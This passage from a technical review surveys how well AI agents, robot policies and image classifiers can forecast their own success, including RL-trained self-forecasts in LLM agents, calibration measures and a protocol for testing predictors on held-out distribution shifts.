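GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 to 15 points, compared with 22 to 41 for the small models. Much of this difference arose because GLM-5.2 succeeded more often. On the easier tasks, the three models' average forecasts differed by at most 9 points, while their success rates differed by up to 31. For one of the harder tasks, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Even GLM-5.2's Brier score on the easier tasks, 0.21, was slightly worse than the 0.20 it would have got by forecasting 73% every time.

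### Rewarding an agent for honest forecasts

These models were not trained to make their forecasts. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to forecast its own success. At each step, the agent writes an action and then its estimated chance of eventually completing the task, as a number from 0 to 100.

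The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the agent attempt the same task several times and makes outputs that earned more than the group's average more likely. In the live version, the agent made six attempts per task. Each attempt ends in success (Y = 1) or failure (Y = 0), and this outcome serves as the label for every step of that attempt. A stated confidence c, written as a fraction, then earns

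reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

which is 1 minus the Brier score of that forecast. Stating 0.3 earns 0.91 if the attempt fails and 0.51 if it succeeds.

Let p be the true chance of success given everything that has happened so far in the attempt. Because the Brier score is strictly proper, the agent maximizes its expected reward by stating c = p, which gives an expected reward of 1 − p(1 − p).

The agent's actions also affect its probability of success, p, so rewarding only its forecasts could give it a bad incentive. Certain failure would earn as much as certain success, because both are perfectly predictable. But Hathidara also rewards success. For an agent with honest forecasts, the two rewards add up to 1 + p² on average, which increases with p, so the agent still does best by trying to succeed. In the live tests, training did not noticeably reduce the share of tasks completed.

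The live experiments also added a small reward meant to spread the forecasts out. In one version this was 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), where c is the forecast, which discourages forecasts near 0 and 1. It also moves the best forecast from the true success probability p to (p + 0.2)/1.4, so an agent with no chance of success should state about 14%. This probably explains much of that version's remaining calibration error, since its average confidence was 16%, close to the 18% that the formula gives for the average success rate per step.

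### Results on recorded attempts

Hathidara first trained the agent on recordings of itself from before the training, in three text environments: ALFWorld (a household game), TextWorld (a set of text adventures) and WebShop (a simulated online store). The table gives AUROCs on recordings withheld from training.

| Predictor | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
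| Stated confidence after training | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Step number and output length only | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Trained confidence, adjusted for step number and length | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Certainty of the untrained model's word choices | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

Training raised the AUROC from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. The WebShop figure is the least certain because it is based on about 20 successful steps. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output did better than the trained agent in two of the three environments. The trained forecasts contained some information beyond these two variables, since their AUROC stayed above chance after an adjustment for both.

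The last row uses the probabilities that the untrained model assigned to its own words. These require no extra computation, and in ALFWorld they predicted success better than the trained forecasts did. Training made this signal less useful, and in TextWorld and WebShop its AUROC fell below 0.5.

On WebShop, Hathidara also compared six forms of the forecasting reward. The resulting AUROCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.88, and the differences were no larger than chance could explain. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so the comparison doesn't show that all six rewards produce equally calibrated forecasts. One of the rewards was based on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, |c − Y|, and an agent maximizes that reward by stating 0 or 1 instead of the true probability.

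### Easy tasks, good attempts and late steps

A step in a successful attempt may have a higher forecast than a step in a failed one for three different reasons. The task may be easy, the attempt may be going well, or the two steps may come at different distances from the end. An ordinary AUROC mixes all three, so Hathidara calculated four versions:

- The *pooled* AUROC compares any step of a successful attempt with any step of a failed one.
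- The *between-task* AUROC first replaces each forecast with the average for its task, so it measures only whether the agent is more confident on tasks where it succeeds more often.
- The *within-task* AUROC compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes the effect of difficulty.
- The *depth-matched* AUROC compares attempts at the same task at the same step number, which also removes the effect of timing.

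These comparisons need several attempts at each task, so Hathidara ran them on agents trained and tested in live ALFWorld games. The four trained versions differed in the details of the reward.

| AUROC | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, first forecast only | 0.56 | 0.64–0.70 |
| Pooled, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Between-task, first three steps | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
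| Within-task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |

The pooled improvement came mainly from better forecasts of which tasks the agent would fail. Training did not measurably improve the agent's ability to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, and the depth-matched AUROC showed no clear change either. The within-task evidence is limited because only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after training.

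The training method helps explain this. When all six attempts at a task fail, lower forecasts score better at every step, including the first, so the agent learns to be less confident about tasks of that kind. It can learn to tell successful attempts from failed ones only when a group contains both, and only if something it can observe during an attempt indicates whether that attempt will succeed.

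Training mainly made the forecasts informative earlier. In a test on 64 tasks, the untrained agent's first forecast was exactly 50% every time when it always chose its most likely output. The trained agents' first forecasts distinguished between tasks to some extent, before the agents had seen the result of any action. After three steps, the untrained agent had largely caught up. It succeeded 36% of the time in the half of the tasks where it was then most confident, compared with 20% overall. The trained agents succeeded 35% to 36% of the time in the half where they were most confident.

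### How much of the calibration is the base rate?

Training also reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) in live ALFWorld from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but most of that reduction could come from learning a single number.

About 20% of the agent's attempts succeeded, but only about 5% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts lasted much longer. The untrained agent's average confidence was 48%, and training lowered it to between 8% and 16%. A constant forecast of about 5% would have had an ECE near zero and, depending on the agent's exact success rate, a Brier score between 0.044 and 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores were in the same range. Hathidara acknowledges that much of the improvement in both measures comes from learning the base rate.

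The forecasts from the first three steps show a little more skill. The trained agents' Brier scores on these steps were 0.14 to 0.16, compared with 0.15 to 0.16 for a constant forecast. Of the 10% of these steps with the highest confidence, 49% led to success before training and 56% to 66% did after.

### Tests in an environment absent from training

Hathidara trained a separate agent for each environment and tested it on new tasks in that environment. The training was repeated in TextWorld, which the paper calls a "transfer" from ALFWorld. After this training, the within-task AUROC for the first three steps was 0.51, barely better than guessing, and an agent rewarded only for writing its forecast in the right format reached 0.52. In live WebShop games, the agent succeeded in less than 2% of attempts, too few to evaluate its forecasts properly.

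These results therefore don't show how accurately an agent trained in ALFWorld would predict its own success in TextWorld or WebShop. If the agent has mainly learned that it usually fails, it could greatly underestimate its chance of success in an environment where it usually succeeds.

In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) used a related method, training a separate logistic regression on 48 features of an agent's run, such as how the certainty of its word choices changed from step to step. On GAIA, a benchmark of difficult tasks that require planning and tools, a version trained on several other datasets had the lowest ECE of the methods compared. This test is more relevant to new environments than Hathidara's tests, but the method needs the complete run, so it can't warn that an agent is about to fail.

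The regression's results within a single benchmark also show that a low ECE is not enough. On Humanity's Last Exam, the regression corrected the agents' overconfidence but was hardly better than their stated confidence at identifying which answers were right. The ECE fell from 0.66 for stated confidence to 0.03 for the best version of the regression, while the AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64.

### Why calibrated steps do not make a calibrated forecast

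Another approach is to ask the agent how likely each step is to succeed and multiply the probabilities. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin and colleagues show that this can fail even if every probability is perfectly calibrated.

Suppose a task has two steps and a hidden coin decides whether each succeeds. The agent can't see the coin, so it correctly gives each step a 50% chance. Multiplying gives 25% for the whole task. If both steps succeed on heads, the true chance is 50%. If the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the true chance is zero. In general, for steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between their outcomes,

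P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

so the product is right only when the correlation is zero.

In ALFWorld, Lin and colleagues found that multiplying an agent's success rates at each step underestimated how often it got every step right, because correct steps tended to occur together. They counted a step as correct if ALFWorld's built-in planner showed that it did not take the agent further from its goal. For an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance that all were correct, but they were all correct 62% of the time. Over 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%.

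Multiplying an agent's stated confidences can overestimate its chance of getting a whole chain of answers right, because small amounts of overconfidence accumulate. In chains of four separate questions, the expected calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for stated confidence in single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the product over the whole chain. In the one type of chain where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence in the single answers mattered about ten times as much as the correlation.

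### Calibration at each point in a run

A simpler method is to ask the agent for its chance of completing the whole task and compare that forecast with the final outcome. Lin and colleagues do this at several checkpoints during each run. They calculate the ordinary expected calibration error (ECE) on the forecasts from all checkpoints together and call the result the *trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error*, or TC-ECE. If every step is a checkpoint, a 50-step run counts ten times as much as a 5-step run.

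Stated confidence was compared with a logistic regression that used only the step number. HotpotQA, in the first row, is a set of questions that require facts from more than one document.

| Agent and task | Success rate | TC-ECE: stated, step number | AUROC: stated, step number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | 0.125, 0.046 | 0.59, 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | 0.209, 0.021 | 0.53, 0.76 |
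| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | 0.650, 0.009 | 0.29, 0.77 |

The regression learned from the outcomes of other runs on the same task, which especially helps its calibration. But in ALFWorld it also had a much higher AUROC, and the Llama agent tended to be more confident in the runs that failed than in those that succeeded. On HotpotQA the AUROCs were too close to distinguish reliably.

Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the same HotpotQA questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B (72% compared with 66%), but its calibration error (TC-ECE) was about twice as high, at 0.248. This is further evidence that a more capable agent isn't necessarily better calibrated. Gemini's forecasts ranked its runs better than the step number did, but the step number was almost uninformative because the runs were short and similar in length.

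### Overconfidence late in a run

TC-ECE can hide errors that change direction during a run. On HotpotQA, the Qwen agent's forecasts of success were 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. A single correction fitted to all steps reduced the TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the average forecast minus the success rate at each step, with its sign.

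An agent can become overconfident without raising its forecast. Suppose half of all runs succeed within 20 steps and the rest continue to step 50 and fail. An agent that always states a 50% chance of success is calibrated at the start, but after step 20 its forecast is 50 points too high, because every remaining run will fail. The agent could predict this from the step number alone. In ALFWorld, the Qwen3.5-9B agent's forecasts were 12 points too low on average over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten.

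An agent that predicts its failure only after making a mistake may do so too late to help. In ALFWorld runs that contained a mistake, the first one came on average about a third of the way through for the Qwen agent and a fifth of the way through for the Llama agent. The agents' stated confidence in those mistaken actions averaged about 85%. They later recovered from the mistake in about 60% of these runs but completed the task in 10% or fewer, often because too few steps remained.

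Research agents also give little early warning of failure. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five models that searched the web to answer difficult questions. The models' stated confidence had an average AUROC of only about 0.60 halfway through a run and less than 0.70 when 90% of the run was complete, compared with 0.85 at the end. Combining stated confidence with measures of the model's certainty about its words did not help.

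Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing their approach. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, agents changed search direction at least once in 87% of runs and averaged 8.5 changes per run. An agent's confidence in a line of search it later abandons is a poor predictor of whether its final answer will be right. The correlation between confidence and success stayed below 0.15 in the steps before the last change and rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 within five steps after it. In their experiments, letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence was low worked better than intervening during the run.

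## Designing a test on held-out shifts

Researchers tested the eight predictors below in very different ways, and they tested two of them only under unchanged conditions. The table counts a shift only if the predictor had not learned from any outcomes under that shift.

| Study | Withheld from the predictor | Distinct shifts | True results | Measure | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
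| Zhang and colleagues, robot hand | Eight altered simulators and the real hand | 9 | Simulated and real | Correlation, ranking | None, since the score is not a return |
| Majumdar and colleagues | Changed light, background, objects, people, table height | 12 | Real | Average gap, rank correlation | Size given without direction |
| *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* | Coloured cloths, small and large toys, new objects to handle | 4 | Real | Correlation, rank violation | Too low |
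| Badithela and colleagues | New scenes of the same kind | 0 | Real | Interval width, and coverage in simulation | Simulator too low, then corrected |
| Farid and colleagues | New environments of the same kind, and real robots | 1 | Mostly simulated | Error rate and its upper bound | Bound 2 to 3 points above the error in simulation |
| *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* | Whole benchmarks | 20 | Real answers | AUROC, expected calibration error | Size given without direction |
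| Ge and colleagues | Whole benchmarks | 2 | Real results | AUROC | Not measured |
| Hathidara | New tasks in the same environment | 0 | Simulated | AUROC, calibration error, Brier score | Too high, much less so after training |

Only Majumdar's group and the *General Scales* study measured forecast error under several shifts, and neither measure distinguishes forecasts that were too high from those that were too low.

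### How far from the familiar

The mildest test uses new episodes under the same conditions. If a predictor learned from runs at tables 70, 75 and 80 cm high, the testers run the arm again at those heights. This shows whether the predictor has fitted chance details of its data, but a predictor that memorized a success rate for each height would still pass.

New settings of a known factor are harder. The predictor can interpolate between known heights at 77 cm but has to extrapolate at 85 cm, so testers should report the two results separately. Five of the eight altered robot-hand simulators tested this kind of shift, since they only varied conditions that the policy and the dynamics model had trained with. The other three added disturbances that were new to both, such as wind.

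A test can also hold out a whole kind of shift. For example, the predictor might learn from changes in lighting, camera position and clutter, then forecast the effect of table height without any outcomes from unusual heights. RoboART and the Veo simulator came close to this standard, since neither learned from outcomes in any changed condition. Information can still leak in through the choice of settings, because identifying the best settings for RoboART requires outcomes from changed conditions.

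The most severe design holds out a whole benchmark or site. A new warehouse, for example, has different tables, lamps, objects and staff, and a different mix of easy and hard cases, so many things change at once, including some that nobody listed.

This order describes how much help the predictor gets, but a test that gives little help can still be easy if the new site resembles the old ones. *Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) used data on 5,700 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner. The researchers sorted 21 research groups into four clusters as stand-ins for continents, learned dosing rules from three clusters, and tested them on the fourth. Rules designed to withstand shifts did about as well as ordinary ones, possibly because the fourth cluster was never very different from the other three. They did better than ordinary rules in most clusters once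 the researchers added an artificial patient feature whose meaning varied from cluster to cluster. The study tested policies rather than predictors, but a predictor's test can be too easy for the same reason.

### What happened with image classifiers

The clearest evidence that these distances matter comes from image classifiers, for which labelled test sets are plentiful. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues tried to predict a classifier's accuracy on new images without using the labels in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021). For each of twelve networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they measured how much a set of new images differed from familiar ones and fitted a straight line relating that difference to the drop in accuracy.

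The lines were fitted on synthetic shifts such as added noise, fog and JPEG compression, then tested on other synthetic shifts, such as blur, and on six natural ones, including video frames and sketches. Shifts with known similarities were put in the same group, so that a predictor would not be tested on a near-duplicate of a shift it was fitted on.

| Basis of the forecast | Average error, unseen synthetic shifts | Average error, natural shifts |
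|---|---|---|
| Assume no drop in accuracy | 32.8 points | 23.4 points |
| Network's average confidence, no fitting | 7.5 points | about 9 points |
| Fréchet distance | 3.8 points | 11.3 points |
| Proxy A-distance | 5.2 points | 33.5 points |
| Difference of confidences | 3.9 points | 5.0 points |

Fréchet distance compares the averages and spreads of the network's internal features on the two sets of images. The proxy A-distance is 2(1 − 2e), where e is the error rate of a second classifier trained to tell the two sets apart. The difference of confidences is the fall in the network's average confidence. If confidence falls 15 points, from 80% to 65%, and accuracy on familiar images is 76%, the simplest version subtracts 15 points from 76% and predicts an accuracy of 61%. The version in the table first converts the 15-point fall using the fitted line.

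On unseen synthetic shifts, Fréchet distance and the difference of confidences performed equally well. On natural shifts, the error from Fréchet distance tripled and exceeded the error from average confidence, which needs no fitting. The proxy A-distance did worse than assuming that nothing had changed. Holding out only other synthetic shifts would not have revealed either failure.

A correlation would not have revealed the problem either. Across the natural shifts, the proxy A-distance correlated with the actual drop in accuracy more strongly than any other measure except those based on confidence. A high correlation means that some straight line fits the results afterwards, but a forecaster has to use a line fitted beforehand. The correlations reported for robot simulators have the same limitation.

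With only six natural test sets, three of them versions of one dataset, a lead of a point or two means little. The drop in the proxy A-distance's performance is too large to dismiss for that reason. Even the difference of confidences had limits. Its average error was 39 points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to make a classifier fail. Fitting the lines on natural shifts instead of synthetic ones reduced this to 29.

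### Forecasts that are too optimistic for most shifts

In 2022, Garg and colleagues published the confidence threshold method, which RoboART's method resembles. A year later, in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg compared that method, the difference of confidences and two others on 11 datasets, including satellite images and tumour scans. They counted how often a classifier's true error was no higher than the forecast.

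Only 10% to 29% of the forecasts, depending on the method, avoided overestimating accuracy. None of the four methods is meant to give an upper bound on the error rate, but if their forecasts were as likely to be too high as too low, the share would be about 50%. The threshold method had the smallest average error, 6.7 points, but it still overestimated accuracy in 71% of cases, by 8.2 points on average. The overestimates generally grew as real accuracy fell, so the forecasts were least reliable for the most harmful shifts.

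Rosenfeld and Garg then tried to make the forecasts more cautious. For each dataset, they used the other ten to find a constant to subtract from the predicted accuracy, or a factor to scale it by, so that 95% of the forecasts would be cautious enough. They then applied this correction to the dataset they had left out. Of the corrected forecasts, 91% to 94% were cautious enough. With a target of 99%, the figure was 96% to 98%.

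That is fairly close to the target, and this is one of the few direct tests of whether a safety margin learned on some shifts holds on others. But for the threshold method, subtracting a constant as the margin raised the average error from 6.7 points to 15.0 for the 95% target and to 30.9 for the 99% target.

Their own method trains a second classifier to agree with the original on familiar images and to disagree with it as much as possible on new ones. This gives the bound

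error on new images ≤ error on familiar images + (disagreement on new images − disagreement on familiar images) + an allowance for sampling

The bound assumes that a classifier's disagreement with the true labels rises no more on new data than its disagreement with a second classifier trained to disagree with it. The bound held in 99% of cases, with an average error of 14.9 points. It held in only 75% of cases for classifiers whose training had made the network represent familiar and new images similarly. Rosenfeld and Garg had expected this, because such training also limits how far the second classifier can disagree.

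### Leaving out one kind of shift at a time

A developer can test a predictor on unfamiliar shifts with *leave-one-shift-out validation*. For each kind of shift, the developer builds the predictor without any outcomes from that kind, forecasts the agent's success rate under it, and compares the forecast with real trials. Each time, the developer also has to redo every choice that depends on outcomes, including the settings and any correction for bias, without the omitted kind. With S kinds of shift, this gives S forecast errors.

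The errors can also set the width of an interval. Suppose the S kinds of shift and the next one the agent meets are random draws from the same population. The next error is then equally likely to have any rank among the S + 1, so it has a 1/(S + 1) chance of exceeding all S earlier errors. An interval based only on these ranks therefore needs at least 9 kinds of shift for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With 12 kinds, a 90% interval must extend to the largest of the twelve errors.

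The calculation is approximate because the final predictor learns from all S kinds of shift, while each tested version learns from S − 1. The assumption that the kinds are drawn at random is a bigger problem, because developers test the shifts they can think of and arrange.

### More shifts or more trials?

Running a thousand episodes at one new table gives a precise success rate for that table but almost no information about how well the predictor will do at the next one. For claims about new conditions, each shift therefore counts as one observation, however many episodes it includes.

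Suppose the predictor's error varies between shifts with a standard deviation of σ, and a single trial has variance v. With S shifts and n trials in each, the average error has a standard error of

√(σ²/S + v/(Sn))

More trials per shift reduce only the second term. If σ is 10 points and the agent succeeds about half the time, 12 shifts with 200 trials each give a standard error of 3.1 points. Using 24 shifts with 20 trials each gives the same standard error with 480 trials instead of 2,400. An analyst who treated the 2,400 trials as independent would report a standard error of about 1 point. Majumdar and colleagues ran roughly 500 trials on two policies in 12 conditions, which would have been enough to test one policy in about 24 conditions.

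Testing on similar shifts gives a less precise estimate of a predictor's average error than testing on the same number of different ones. RoboART's twelve conditions consist of three colours of light, three backgrounds, four objects, a person and a table height. If forecast errors within a group have a correlation of 0.5 and the groups are independent, the twelve conditions estimate the average error about as precisely as six unrelated ones would. If the errors within each group are identical, the twelve are equivalent to four unrelated conditions.

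Checking intervals takes even more shifts. Suppose a predictor gives a 90% interval for each of 12 held-out shifts, and the testers reject it if four or more results fall outside their intervals. If the predictor's true coverage is 90%, they will wrongly reject it 2.6% of the time, but if its true coverage is only 70%, they will still reject it only 51% of the time.

| Held-out shifts | Misses needed to reject | Rejected if true coverage is 90% | If 80% | If 70% |
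|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 2.6% | 21% | 51% |
| 25 | 6 | 3.3% | 38% | 81% |
| 50 | 10 | 2.5% | 56% | 96% |

Rejecting after three misses in 12 would raise the rate of correct rejections from 51% to 75%, but also raise the rate of wrongful rejections to 11%. These figures hold only if the shifts are unrelated and each has enough trials that noise does not affect whether a result counts as a miss. Four shifts, as in the Veo study, are far too few for such a test.

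### When failures are rare

An agent that rarely fails may show no failures at all during testing. If its failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1%. Testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and they need about 4,700 trials in total.

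Here too, n must count independent examples of whatever the claim is about. Suppose an arm completes 3,000 grasps without a failure, 250 at each of 12 sites. If grasps at the same site are independent, its average failure rate at those sites is probably below 0.1%. The owner may instead want to know the share of new sites where the arm would break down, perhaps because of a reflective floor. For that question n is 12, and the exact bound is 22%.

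A small number of trials can't show which of two forecasts of a rare failure is right. Suppose one predictor forecasts a failure rate of 0.1% and another forecasts 5%. Twenty trials will probably pass without a failure if the first is right, but there is also a 36% chance of this if the second is right. A hundred trials without a failure would make the 5% forecast implausible, but would hardly distinguish 0.1% from 1%. Searching for failures where a predictor forecasts them, as Uesato's group did, can save many trials, provided the new failures resemble the old ones.

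### A protocol

The evidence above suggests seven steps for testing a predictor:

1. Choose the shifts before building the predictor, and preferably let someone else choose them. A developer who already knows how the predictor works may favour changes it handles well. The list should include some changes that seem harmless and some that a camera can't show, such as heavier objects.

2. Record every forecast and interval before the first rollout, along with the main measure of success. This rules out later adjustments like the one to RoboART's threshold for real images. Hathidara fixed the main measure in advance (the within-task AUROC for the first three steps), so readers can tell that the better-looking pooled results were not the main test.

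3. Leave out whole kinds of shift, with near-duplicates grouped together. Fréchet distance looked as good as any other method until the style of shift changed.

4. Compare the predictor with simple baselines. One is the agent's old success rate, and another is that rate minus the average drop under the other shifts. If the old rate does as well as the predictor, the actual drops will show whether the predictor is useless or the shifts were too mild to test it.

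5. Report the result for each shift, including the worst. An average can hide one disastrous forecast among eleven good ones. The worst error also contains the most bad luck, however. With 12 shifts, 20 trials each and success rates near 50%, even perfect forecasts would have a largest apparent error of about 22 points, so the worst case needs fresh trials before anyone draws conclusions from it.

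6. Resample by shift when calculating uncertainty. In a bootstrap, this means drawing whole shifts at random, each with all its trials. Hathidara's live tests resample whole tasks in this way. The intervals for recorded runs resample single steps, and Hathidara acknowledges that they understate the uncertainty because all steps of a run share one outcome.

7. Test again when the policy changes. The difference of confidences improved on plain average confidence for eleven of the twelve image classifiers. The exception had learned from images with synthetic corruptions, so the synthetic shifts used to fit its line probably affected it in an unusual way. A new training method can break a predictor even if the environment stays the same.

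### Forecasts that continue in use

A test on held-out shifts can include only shifts that someone thought of. Rosenfeld and Garg agree that nobody can guarantee a limit on error under shift without assumptions. In their view, people who rely on a method because it worked in past experiments are assuming that the unknown conditions for its success will hold again. Testing on held-out shifts can show that a predictor is bad, as it did with the proxy A-distance, but it can't guarantee that a predictor will work in every future environment.

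Developers can, however, keep scoring forecasts after deployment, when unforeseen shifts occur. Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, propose treating an agent's returns as a time series. They give the example of three imaginary agents whose returns all average 10 while conditions get worse. The average hides that one agent's returns hold steady, another's decline slowly, and the third's start highest and end lowest.

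Their protocol records an agent's returns over many episodes and forecasts the next 100 with a *damped trend*. The method keeps a running estimate of the current level ℓ and of the change per episode b, and forecasts the return h episodes ahead as

ℓ + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) b

where φ is a number below 1 that makes the trend fade. If the level is 200, the change is −2 per episode and φ is 0.9, the forecast is about 188 after ten episodes and levels off at 182. Fujimoto and colleagues surround the forecast with a 99% prediction interval, because 95% intervals from this method tend to be too narrow.

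One study computed intervals for the returns of agents playing Atari games while an attacker altered the screen at random moments. In Pong, the intervals for agents trained with two different algorithms did not overlap, so one agent was clearly better, but in Breakout they did. The study used the intervals to compare agents, but anyone who keeps an agent running can also count how many of its later returns fall inside its interval. That count should not use the plotted curves, because each point is a moving average over 25 episodes. Neighbouring points share almost all their data, and 100 episodes contain only four averages with no episodes in common.

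Someone who checks the intervals continually also needs a rule that allows for repeated checks. One option is a running score that starts at 1, triples each time a result falls outside its 90% interval, and shrinks to 7/9 of its value each time a result falls inside. If every interval has at most a 10% chance of a miss, whatever the earlier results, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the true miss rate is 30%, the score will typically reach 20 after about 20 intervals.

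A forecast based on a damped trend continues the recent past, so it can't predict a sudden change that hasn't begun. The first failures after such a change will happen before any score reflects them, which may be acceptable for a robot that sorts toys but not for one that handles glass near people. Scoring in use also covers only the places where someone chose to deploy the agent, so a developer who wants to check the low forecasts has to run supervised trials elsewhere.
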